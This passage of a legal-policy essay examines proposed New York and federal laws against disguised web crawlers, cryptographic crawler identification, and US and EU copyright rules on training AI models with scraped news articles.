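- It publishes or updates at least once a month and has a process for correcting errors.
- It has at least 1,000 monthly users in New York.

The publisher can be based anywhere, as the ZwillGen lawyers Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) point out in *Web Scraping Digest*. The news site in the example would qualify if enough New Yorkers read it.

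A crawler that visits such a site must send an accurate user-agent string with the name and version of the software and the company behind it. For the new company, that could be as short as this:

```
ExampleBot/2.1 (Example Search Inc.)
```

The crawler must also disclose its purpose, including every use that "could" be made of the site's content. Martinez and colleagues doubt that all of this will fit in a user-agent string, but only the name, version and company have to go there, and the bill seems to let operators state the purposes in any format the publisher can read. The bigger problem is that "could" covers uses the operator doesn't control. A search company can explain what it plans to do with an article, but Common Crawl gives its archive to anyone and can't list everything that other people might do with it.

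Failing to disclose these things is a violation only if the operator also deploys the crawler in a way that would "damage, impair or burden" the site's operation or otherwise cause it economic harm. Yet under the enforcement clause, the attorney general need not prove that anyone was injured. The most natural reading is that the state must show that this kind of crawling would do harm, but not that it did. Economic harm is a low bar, since a publisher could say that a disguised training crawler cost it a licence fee even if the visit cost almost nothing.

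The penalty is up to $15,000 a day for each violation, but the bill doesn't define what counts as one violation. Suppose a disguised crawler visits 100 covered sites every day for 30 days. A court could impose at most $450,000 if the whole operation counts as one violation, or $45 million if each site counts separately.

The bill's text gives only the attorney general the power to sue, but accounts of the bill differ on whether publishers could sue too. New York courts sometimes infer a private right to sue from a statute that doesn't mention one, but they are reluctant to do so when the legislature has put a public official in charge of enforcement.

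To find out who is crawling its site, a publisher could ask a court clerk, before filing any lawsuit, for a subpoena that orders an internet service provider to identify an alleged violator and preserve evidence. The clerk "shall" issue it, and the publisher doesn't have to show any harm first. New York normally requires a court order for disclosure before a lawsuit. Martinez and colleagues note that nothing seems to limit how the publisher uses the name, so it could threaten or bring a different claim, such as breach of contract.

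The subpoena may work badly against the crawlers that publishers most want to catch. If a scraper routes its traffic through home internet connections, the internet provider can only name the household. The publisher would then have to trace the proxy company that supplied the connection. Even then, the subpoena would help only if that company kept records, counts as a "service provider" under the bill, and falls under a New York court's jurisdiction.

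Both houses had passed the bill by 5 June 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026), the state's broadcasters and newspaper publishers lobbied for it. The headline was premature, because the bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval. The bill also wouldn't ban scraping by bots that identify themselves. It was still awaiting her decision in mid-October, and by early December there seem to have been no reports that she had signed or vetoed it.

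Hochul's other decisions are only weak evidence of what she will do with the crawler bill. Clark (2026) reports in *Full list* that Hochul finished acting on a batch of 61 bills on 23 November and vetoed 21 of them, including one that would have made generative AI systems warn users about inaccurate answers. Hochul signed at least five others after lawmakers agreed to amend them next year. A similar agreement could narrow the crawler bill's definitions without a veto. The bill would take effect 90 days after becoming law.

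### The federal Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced H.R. 9915 in Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill covers every website, including social networks, shops and search engines. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission* reports that the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, wrote the bill.

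The version that the U.S. House of Representatives received contains two prohibitions. The first, which resembles New York's, forbids deploying a bot in a manner "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" a site's technical or commercial operation unless the bot has disclosed its identity and purpose. The disclosure must include any "proposed" use of the pages, such as search indexing, training or live retrieval. This is easier to satisfy than New York's requirement because operators must disclose only what they plan to do with the content, not everything that could happen to it.

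The second prohibition forbids intentionally making a bot look like a human user "for use in connection with a generative AI model or service". A violation doesn't require harm, so an AI company could violate it by sending a site one disguised request, even if the request had no measurable effect on the site.

| | New York, S9934A | Federal, H.R. 9915 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites protected | News sources with 1,000 monthly users in New York | All websites and online services |
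| Uses to disclose | Every use the content could have | Proposed uses |
| Hiding is unlawful if | It would burden the site or cause it economic harm | It is likely to burden the site technically or commercially, or the bot poses as a person in connection with generative AI |
| Maximum penalty | $15,000 a day per violation | $53,000 per violation |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |
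| Latest stage | Passed by the legislature, with no reported decision by the governor | Referred to a House committee, with a Senate version introduced in November |

H.R. 9915 also applies to anyone who "directs" or "causes" the use of a stealth bot. Brown (2026) warns in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that companies would need to know how their data suppliers work. This provision may be the bill's most effective, because a scraping service that hides behind home connections is hard to trace, but the AI company that hires it usually has a known name and address. The provision might not cover a company that only bought a finished dataset.

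Publishers couldn't sue under the federal bill either, but state attorneys general could seek damages on behalf of their residents. The bill doesn't authorize the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write regulations, although another clause refers to regulations made under the bill. So the FTC couldn't use it to set a standard way to declare a crawler's purpose, and operators would have to guess what a court would accept.

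The bill was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in late September, according to Brown. Publishers lobbied for it in Washington that month, as Stan (2026) reports in *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate bill of the same name on 18 November with the support of 131 organisations, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). If neither version becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

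Two other proposals have a similar purpose. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group for online advertising, has drafted an AI Accountability for Publishers Act based on unjust enrichment, the idea that someone who profits unfairly at another's expense should pay for it. A federal unjust enrichment claim could avoid the problem Reddit had in New York, where copyright law displaced its state-law claim. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft. The other proposal is Britain's Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill.

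### Why publishers want names

Publishers argue that a site can't allow, refuse or charge a visitor that it can't identify. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) says that disguised crawlers make it hard for operators to know who is using their systems and what happens to their content. Tim Kennedy, president of Advance Media New York, told Government Technology that publishers pay for defensive technology and also lose revenue when bots take their work. He describes New York's bill as requiring only "a basic level of transparency".

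The argument is strongest when a publisher is trying to sell access. If the news site charges one cent per article, a crawler that identifies itself must pay or leave, while a disguised one gets the article free by posing as a reader. Companies that identify their crawlers then have a reason to stop, because their competitors can avoid paying. Publishers don't need a law that makes every crawler pay, but the market works only if cheating is riskier than paying. The News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* calls the bill a first step towards a working market for news content.

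TollBit makes much the same case in *New federal bill could help websites take control of their content* (2026) and prefers the federal bill because it covers the whole country and every type of site. TollBit sells publishers a service for charging AI crawlers, so it would gain customers if it became illegal for crawlers to disguise themselves.

Names would also help sites manage their servers. If a faulty crawler downloads the same files thousands of times, a site that knows who runs it can email the operator to get it fixed. Without a name, the site has to block IP addresses and risks blocking readers who share them.

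The bills may not change how the worst offenders behave. Studies from 2025 found that the best-known AI crawlers mostly identified themselves and followed robots.txt, so the bills matter most for operators that already hide, and American courts can't reach some of those. EFF accepts that aggressive crawling can slow sites down or take them offline. But Daly and Noble (2026), writing for EFF in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, argue that the bill is poorly targeted. A badly configured crawler can overwhelm a site while identifying itself correctly, and the bill's first prohibition wouldn't cover that.

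### How much software the definitions cover

NetChoice (2026), a trade group whose members include large technology companies, asked New York's Assembly to reject S9934A. It objected that the definitions would cover routine functions such as search indexing and security scanning, and that an operator could be liable without knowing it had done anything wrong. Both points are fair, even though NetChoice's members have an obvious interest in cheap access to news. The bill does not excuse an operator who forgets to update a version number, although the state would still have to meet the harm requirement.

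The definitions may cover even more than NetChoice suggests. Both bills list "client" and "user agent" as kinds of crawler or bot, and an ordinary web browser is both. Chrome sends its name and version but not the reason its user wants a page, so on a literal reading every copy of Chrome is a stealth bot. The harm requirement protects most readers, but it protects those with ad blockers less clearly, because blocking advertisements costs the site money. An attorney general is unlikely to sue ordinary readers, and a court would probably find a narrower meaning. Still, the drafters could avoid the problem by limiting the definition to software that requests pages without a person choosing each one.

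AI agents are harder to deal with, because a person does choose the task. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the shopping assistant as the user's tool under computer-crime law. H.R. 9915 would make that less important, because its definition of a bot includes AI agents and its second prohibition depends on whether somebody disguised one as a human for use with generative AI. Perplexity could answer that it merely left the browser's normal name in place and didn't pretend to be human, but the bill's words "conceal, or obscure" make that defence risky.

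### Who needs to crawl anonymously

Some investigations fail if the crawler announces itself. Suppose a reporter checks whether a retailer charges more in one neighbourhood than another by using a program that requests the same product from several places and compares the prices. If every request names the newspaper and describes the project, the retailer can show the program the standard price each time. Brown reports that Re:Create, a coalition that campaigns for balanced copyright law, has raised this objection to the federal bill, citing dynamic pricing and algorithmic discrimination as examples.

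Security researchers have the same difficulty with phishing sites. Many of these sites show a harmless page to visitors that look like security scanners and a fake bank login to ordinary browsers. A scanner that identified itself would see only the harmless page. Brown says lawyers gathering evidence and companies comparing prices also have a reason to stay unnamed.

*“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (Noble, 2026) rejects the sinister label and describes these crawlers as ordinary tools for collecting public web data without disclosing who is using them. On this view, anonymous crawling is an extension of anonymous reading, such as looking at a newspaper's front page without having to give a name or a reason.

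The comparison with reading works for the reporter, who looks at a few hundred pages, but is weak for a company that copies every article on a site to compete with it. The publisher has a strong need to know who is copying everything, but no practical need to know why one person reads one article. Volume and commercial use would be better dividing lines than anonymity. The first federal prohibition moves partly in that direction because it applies only when crawling is likely to burden the site.

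How well that requirement protects the reporter depends on what "commercial operation" means. A few hundred requests won't burden a large retailer's servers. The retailer may lose customers after the story is published, but that harm comes from the story, not from how the bot visited the site. A court would probably accept that distinction, but a cautious newsroom might still drop the project, especially if its lawyers can't rule out a penalty of $53,000 for each request.

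The second prohibition is a more serious threat because it applies whether or not anyone is harmed. If the reporter uses a generative AI agent to browse the shop like a customer, the reporter is intentionally making a bot look human in connection with generative AI. A security scanner that uses a language model to recognise fake login pages has the same problem. These tools are becoming common, so a rule aimed at AI companies could eventually cover most automated investigations.

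New York's bill is less dangerous to such work because it protects only news sources. A reporter could still investigate a retailer anonymously. The people most at risk are those who study news sites, such as a researcher recording how a partisan site quietly changes its stories. The site could use the clerk's subpoena to try to unmask the researcher, even if the attorney general did nothing. In *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul* (Alajaji and Noble, 2026), the organisations tell Hochul that the bill, presented as protection for local journalism, harms free expression.

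Only public officials could enforce these bills, so a company couldn't use them to sue its critics, but an official could still use them to retaliate. In November 2023 the attorney general of Texas began investigating Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after it reported that advertisements on X had appeared beside extremist posts. An official who wanted to punish a similar project could use H.R. 9915 if the researchers had hidden their identity. The FTC's usual jurisdiction mostly excludes genuine non-profits, but the bill wouldn't limit state attorneys general in this way.

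Opponents could also challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, since the government itself would be imposing the rule. In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a village's requirement that people get a permit before going door to door to promote a cause, partly because it took away their anonymity. The states would reply that a crawler collects information and doesn't promote anything, and that the bills regulate commercial harm. That reply is stronger for a crawler that collects AI training data than for one a reporter uses, which is another reason to write an exception for journalism and research into the law rather than leave it to judges.

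If an exception protected "researchers", an AI company would call its crawler a research project. The legislature could instead exempt anyone who collects only a small number of pages from a site, counted across every IP address the operator uses. That cap would leave room for a price investigation without exempting the copying of a newspaper's archive. Large anonymous studies would exceed the cap, but lawmakers could exempt them separately under conditions borrowed from the EU's rules on research access, such as independence from commercial interests.

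### Proving a crawler's name

Disclosure is useful to a site only if it can check what a crawler tells it. Lists of network addresses help, but they go out of date, and they fail when several customers of a cloud company share an address or when an agent runs on its user's own computer. Cryptographic signatures avoid these problems. The best-known method, called Web Bot Auth, works roughly like this:

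1. The crawler's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. The crawler uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

An impostor can copy a crawler's name but can't produce its signature without the private key. It also can't reuse a signature recorded on another site, because each signature is tied to one site and soon expires. The IETF set up a working group on the method in 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests that year.

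A valid signature proves only that the request came from whoever controls the key, not that a self-described search company won't train a model on the page. But if the crawler signs its declared purpose as part of the request, the site can keep the message as evidence of exactly what the operator said, and the operator couldn't easily claim that somebody else had sent it.

Signatures also don't help a site detect a crawler that doesn't sign, because human readers don't sign their requests either. A site could refuse all unsigned requests, but then people would have to identify themselves to read the news. Anonymous credentials could partly solve this problem. A trusted body checks an operator and gives it tokens that prove it is registered without revealing which operator it is. A newsroom could then crawl the site of a retailer it was investigating and show that it was accountable to somebody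 without giving its name. Legislators would have to decide who may issue the tokens and whether a court can order the issuer to reveal an operator's name.

### Protection in exchange for a name

As drafted, the bills give a crawler nothing in return for identifying itself honestly. H.R. 9915 leaves every other legal claim untouched, so if the new company's crawler identifies itself, the news site can block it and knows whom to sue. The site will continue to admit Google, because it recognises the name. An identification requirement on its own could therefore strengthen Google, even though supporters present it as protection against powerful technology companies.

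A legislature could instead make identification the condition for an access right. A modest version would combine it with a liability shield and a contract override:

A law could, for example, provide that an operator is not liable for trespass or breach of standard terms merely for collecting public web data, if its crawler accurately identifies itself, declares its purposes and keeps to a reasonable rate.

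The news site could still refuse the crawler or charge for access. The new company would know that an honest mistake about a site's terms couldn't ruin it. If it declared that it was building a search index and then trained a model, it would lose the protection and could face a penalty for the false declaration. Anonymous crawlers would stay under existing law, so the reporter would be no worse off than today. EFF might object, because the legal protection it drafted in 2013 would have covered people who change their user-agent strings.

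This version would not give the company access to the article. That would require an equal-access duty, which can hardly work without identification because a site has to know which crawlers are comparable before it can treat them alike. Publishers would resist such a duty because they want crawlers to identify themselves so that they can refuse access, though they might accept a duty limited to search if they could also control AI uses.

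Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act of June 2026 combines the two ideas. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that the bill would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents and that its full title includes the words "Access" and "Nondiscriminatory Transfer." The bill concerns agents that act for consumers, such as by booking trips or shopping, so it wouldn't obviously help a company that crawls for its own search index. Warner also sponsored the ACCESS Act of 2019, which Kadri's proposal builds on.

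A registry would shut out newcomers if it set conditions like those in the EU's rules for sharing Google's search data. Registration should therefore be quick and nearly automatic, requiring a verified name, a contact address and a signing key. The regulator should remove operators that lie or overload sites. Some bad crawlers would get in for a while, but sites could report them by name.

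## US copyright law: access to a page is not permission to train on it

Suppose the new company's crawler identifies itself accurately and a law requires the news site to send it the article. If the company then saves the text to train a language model, it still needs the copyright owner's permission or a legal defence.

A reader's browser makes a copy too, but a publisher who puts an article online for free expects people to open it. A company training a model makes more copies. It downloads the page, strips out the menus and advertisements, stores the text in a dataset and copies the dataset to the machines that train the model. The model may also memorise passages, and lawyers disagree about whether the model then counts as a copy.

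A publisher that registered its articles in time can claim at least $750 for each work infringed. For 10,000 articles, that comes to $7.5 million if the court counts each one separately. The AI company's main defence is fair use, which it has to prove.

### The four factors applied to a news article

Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
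2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took
4. the effect on the work's value or potential market

On the first factor, a use is "transformative" if it has a different purpose or character from the original. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court treated this as a matter of degree and made it harder to excuse a commercial use that serves the same purpose as the original. The new company would argue that people read the article for news, while its model only learns how language works. That argument is persuasive if the product writes code or translates contracts, but much less so if it answers questions about the day's events.

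The second factor helps the company a little, because the article is already published and mostly factual. Under the third, copying the whole article may not hurt the company much, because courts have accepted complete copying where the purpose required it. Google scanned millions of whole books to make them searchable, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that this was fair use.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. The model might reproduce the article for people who would otherwise have visited the site. The publisher might lose a fee for licensing the article as training data. Or the model might produce so many competing articles that fewer people read the publisher's, even if none of them copies a sentence. Lawyers call this last harm market dilution.

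Under these factors, a search index that shows links is safer than training. Live retrieval is riskier than training because the system may give a reader the substance of a single article on the subject they asked about.

### Three rulings on training

Two federal judges in the Northern District of California ruled on AI training within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books, and Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on the books was fair use. Alsup had earlier dismissed X's case against Bright Data. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors whose books it had used to train its Llama models.

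The judges agreed that training uses books for a new purpose. Alsup called it "spectacularly" transformative, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*. The authors suing in his case hadn't alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. Chhabria thought a model takes in books to learn statistical patterns, which is different from reading them, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. He thought this new purpose outweighed the large profits Meta expected from its models.

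Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about market harm. Alsup compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because no child can write thousands of books in a day. He thought AI could "flood the market" with articles as well as books, and that authors with better evidence of this would often win, as Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* reports. Meta won because the authors in his case had presented "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" (quoted in Sookman, 2025).

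Chhabria has the better argument on this point. The fourth factor is about effects on a market, and an analogy with schools can't replace evidence of how a machine that writes for millions of people affects that market. But dilution is the hardest kind of harm to prove, because a publisher must separate the effect of AI articles from everything else that has been reducing its readership.

The third ruling came from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, and went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine for legal research that competed with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Court opinions are free for anyone to use, but Westlaw's editors write short summaries of the opinions' legal points, called headnotes. A contractor used thousands of headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with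 passages from opinions. ROSS trained its software on the memos. On 29 September 2026 the court held that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use.

ROSS argued that its customers never saw a headnote. The court replied that training was only an intermediate step towards a product with the same purpose as Westlaw, and called the use "minimally transformative at best" (TechSpot, *A court just ruled*, 2026). *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the judges distinguished the cases ROSS relied on. Google's book search could send readers to buy a book, while ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw. In older software cases, programmers had to copy code to learn how to make programs work together, but the judges said "ease is not a justification for copying" when ROSS could have written its own questions from about ten million free opinions.

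In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She noted that ROSS's software was not generative AI, because it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. The ruling therefore doesn't decide whether a chatbot's developer may train on news. Copyright lawyers nonetheless expect parties to test its reasoning in the pending cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

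That reasoning would hurt the new company most if it built a news assistant. The publisher could say that the assistant, like ROSS's search engine, serves the same purpose as the material it learned from. The comparison is weaker for a general-purpose model, which has many other uses. The company could also say that it needs far more varied text than anyone gives away. Publishers can point out that in 2025 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and its collaborators trained models entirely on public-domain and openly licensed text, and that these models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 models of the same size. But those models were small and well behind the best of their time.

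### How the developers got their copies

None of the three cases was about pages crawled from the open web, but each judge still had to decide how much it mattered where the copies came from, and they disagreed.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and thrown the paper away. Alsup held that scanning the bought books was fair use because each digital copy replaced a printed one. He refused to excuse the pirated copies, which Anthropic kept in a permanent library, including some it had decided not to train on. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over its pirated copies, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books.

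Alsup wrote that downloading a pirated book would be "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the developer trained on it at once and then deleted it. He added that he didn't need to decide the case on that rule, so this strictest version of his view isn't binding (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025)). He also doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating books that it could have bought or "otherwise accessed lawfully" (Fortune's *AI training is fair use, federal judge rules* (2025)). A free news article isn't for sale as a single copy, but people can access it lawfully.

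Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of the training they were made for. According to MBHB's *Copywrong*, the source of the copies decided part of Alsup's case but was "a distinction without a difference" for Chhabria. He accepted that piracy might be evidence of bad faith, but he was unsure whether bad faith should count at all and thought it changed nothing in Meta's case.

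ROSS's conduct is closest to what a crawler might do. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* reports Thomson Reuters' argument that it refused to license its content to ROSS, which then obtained it through the contractor. Brinsa describes a footnote in which the judges listed ROSS's own attempts to get into Westlaw. ROSS had tried to use a law firm's credentials after learning that this would break Westlaw's terms. One employee asked for an account while posing as a solo lawyer, and another used a student account without revealing his employer. The judges wrote that this counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters.

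The new company could face the same accusation if its crawler posed as a reader to get past the news site's filter. It would face little risk on this point if it fetched the article openly from a site that allowed its crawler. Most crawling falls between those cases, such as when a crawler ignores robots.txt or terms it never accepted and still receives the page. None of the three rulings decides whether a judge should count that against a developer.

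### The newspapers' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The first ruling on whether training on news articles is fair use will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who dismissed Ziff Davis's claim about robots.txt. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined its case with about a dozen similar ones from newspapers and authors and sent them to Stein. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

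OpenAI argues that its models learn from articles and that this is transformative. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million chats and found 24 outputs that repeated the publishers' text verbatim, fewer than one in 800,000 chats. If the count is right, it is strong evidence that people rarely use ChatGPT to read copied articles. It does not measure how many people read a paraphrased answer and never visit the newspaper's website.

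The publishers answer that neither training nor live retrieval is fair use, and that they never gave an implied licence by leaving pages open (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). An implied licence would help a crawler's operator more than fair use, because the operator wouldn't have to justify its purpose or disprove market harm. But such a licence is hard to infer from a site like the example's news site, whose robots.txt file disallows every crawler except Google's.

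The publishers have a better case on lost licence fees than the book authors had. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count these fees. Counting them involves circular reasoning, since a publisher loses a fee only if the law already requires the developer to pay one. But Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that the trial judge in ROSS's case counted harm to "a potential market for AI training data". Stein must also follow *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the federal appeals court in New York counted lost fees from photocopying journal articles because a working system for licensing them already existed. News publishers can show signed contracts, such as Amazon's 2025 agreement to pay *The New York Times* a reported $20–25 million a year to use its content in AI products.

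In November 2025 another judge in the same court, Colleen McMahon, issued an early ruling on live retrieval. She let publishers continue a claim that the AI company Cohere infringed copyright by giving users detailed summaries of the publishers' articles. The publishers will have to show that the summaries took the articles' wording or structure, not just their facts.

On 6 November 2026 Stein allowed outside organisations to file 56 briefs, and he does not appear to have ruled on fair use by early December. No American court seems to have decided yet whether a developer may train a generative model on articles scraped from open pages. The losing side will almost certainly appeal Stein's decision.

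### The Copyright Office, the White House and Congress

The US Copyright Office published the most detailed official analysis in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report *Generative AI Training*. It concluded that no single answer covers all training. It considered non-commercial research likely to be fair use if it doesn't let people reproduce the works. At the other extreme, it considered copying expressive works from pirate sources to produce competing content unlikely to be fair use when licences are reasonably available. The Office accepted market dilution as a form of harm before either San Francisco judge had ruled on it. It also thought live retrieval less likely to be transformative when the output summarises a news article instead of linking to it.

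The Office wrote that knowingly using "pirated or illegally accessed works" should weigh against fair use but not decide the question by itself. The phrase "illegally accessed" matters for crawling because it covers more than piracy. A developer that broke into a subscribers' archive would have accessed the articles illegally even if it copied them from the publisher itself. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a developer that only violated a site's terms of service.

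The Office advised Congress to let the licensing market develop before intervening. The White House dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out, and she challenged the dismissal in court. The report doesn't bind judges, but they can use any parts they find convincing.

The White House has taken the developers' side. In July 2025 President Trump said that developers couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from. In its March 2026 legislative recommendations, the administration described training on copyrighted material as lawful but asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rightsholders negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law.

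On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in the combined cases before Stein, arguing that training is highly transformative and that judges should consider it separately from any infringing text a model later produces (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). Sag, a law professor, thinks the department was mostly right. Separating the two makes sense because a developer can train a model without ever showing anyone a copied article. But the fourth factor still applies, since a model can compete with newspapers without copying their sentences.

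The department also warned that compulsory paid licensing would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). That argument is better made to Congress, which can decide whether AI developers deserve a subsidy and who should pay for it. *Scoop* reports that the filing surprised other key agencies (Fischer and Flynn, 2026), so it may not reflect an agreed position across the government.

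Members of Congress have mostly proposed bills that would help rightsholders. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without express prior consent. A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would declare that unauthorized training isn't fair use. Milder bills would make developers disclose what they trained on. One is the CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026. None of these bills appears to have become law.

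Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the new company could owe damages for training on the article even if the page was open to everyone and the company had a legal right to fetch it. A disclosure law would let the news site find out whether its articles were in a training set without first filing a lawsuit.

### Would an access right strengthen a fair use defence?

No court has decided whether access to a public web page includes permission to train on it, because Congress has never created a general right to collect public web data. Any answer is an inference from cases about other kinds of access.

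The argument that a right to crawl would help a fair use defence starts with how developers got the works. Alsup objected to pirating works that the developer could have accessed lawfully, the Copyright Office objected to illegal access, and the Third Circuit objected to getting accounts under false pretences. If a statute entitled the new company to fetch the article, the news site could hardly call the fetch itself misconduct. The company could also argue that Congress had decided automated collection of public pages benefits the public, and judges may consider public benefit alongside the four factors.

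How much this helps the company depends on the form of the right. A liability shield would stop the news site from arguing that the company got its copy through computer trespass, but the site could still argue that the company broke its terms. A contract override would block that argument too. A duty to serve would give the company the strongest position, because the site would have been legally required to send the article. None of these would excuse a crawler that evaded a filter in breach of section 1201.

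Lawful access removes a reason to reject a fair use defence, but it doesn't make a use transformative or undo harm to a market. Someone who lawfully borrows a library book still can't print a thousand copies of it. Meta won on fair use even though it had used pirated copies. ROSS would probably have lost even if Westlaw had given it an account, because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

The federal appeals court in New York, whose decisions bind Stein, has also given little weight to how a defendant obtained a work. In *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), critics of a self-improvement company published parts of its confidential course manual, which a former participant had given them despite promising not to. The court counted this against them but still thought their use was probably fair. In *Swatch v. Bloomberg* (2014), it found that Bloomberg's publication of a recording of a conference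 call with investors was fair use, even though it assumed Bloomberg knew that Swatch had forbidden recording. Both uses served criticism or news reporting, which courts protect more readily than a commercial training set. Still, since improper access did so little harm to these defences, a defendant with a weak fair use defence would probably gain little from showing that it accessed a work properly.

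Publishers can also argue that lawfully fetching a page is different from lawfully owning a copy. Anthropic owned the printed books it scanned, and Alsup's reasoning depended on each scan replacing the paper copy. He also declined to apply the older software cases to the pirated library, partly because the defendants in those cases had bought the copies they started from (Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025)). A company that crawls a page hasn't bought a copy, and its download doesn't replace one it already owned. The company could answer that the news site itself sent the first copy, whereas no pirate site had the authors' permission to send one. This answer is strong if the site chose to open the page, but weaker if a statute forced it to, because the copyright owner then never consented.

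An access right could also change the evidence of market harm. A site that had to serve every qualifying crawler at cost could no longer sell access to its public pages, so a judge might see less of a licensing market for training to damage. But a judge could just as well give lost licence fees more weight, reasoning that Congress took away the site's power to refuse crawlers on the assumption that copyright would still let it charge for training.

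On balance, an access right would probably help most in a close case where the developer's conduct was the main thing against it, and would do little for a company building a substitute for the news site. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by adding a clause to the right:

> *Illustration:* Collecting public web data under this Act neither establishes nor defeats a defence of fair use.

With that clause, a judge couldn't treat the access right as implied permission to copy, and the news site couldn't use its "disallow" line as proof that the new company acted in bad faith. The company would still have to justify how it used the article.

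## Copyright exceptions that already grant a right to mine

In the United States, the new company can't be sure that it may train on the article until a judge has considered its fair use defence. Statutes in the EU, Japan and Singapore let companies copy works for automated analysis, and Britain's lets non-commercial researchers do so. An Indian government committee wants to give AI developers a licence that copyright owners can't refuse. These regimes differ most in whether owners can refuse and whether anyone gets paid.

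### The EU's two exceptions

The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends. Both apply to copyright and to the EU's separate database right, which protects a substantial investment in gathering data even when the data are bare facts.

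Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and public libraries, that mine for scientific research. Copyright owners can't opt out of it, and Article 7 makes any contract term that conflicts with Article 3 unenforceable. A university studying political language could mine the news site's articles even if the site's terms forbade it.

Article 4 covers everyone else and allows mining for any purpose, including commercial ones. The new company would rely on this exception, which is weaker than Article 3 in two ways. It doesn't apply to a work if the copyright owner has reserved the right to mine it. Contracts can also prohibit mining that Article 4 would allow, because Article 7 overrides contract terms that conflict with Article 3 but not those that conflict with Article 4.

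Both exceptions require lawful access. According to the directive's preamble, that includes access to content freely available online, so the company has lawful access to an article that anyone can read. It wouldn't if it had to bypass a paywall.

Owners must reserve their rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner", which for online content means in machine-readable form. The preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. Including terms has caused a lot of trouble, because lawyers write them for people rather than machines to read.

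### Whether a plain-language refusal counts

The German stock photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures listed in a dataset from LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg. The dataset lists the web addresses of billions of images, with a description of each. To build it in 2021, LAION downloaded the images and used software to check that they matched their descriptions. Kneschke's picture was on the website of the photo agency Bigstock, whose terms prohibited automated downloading. He sued LAION over the copy it made by downloading the picture.

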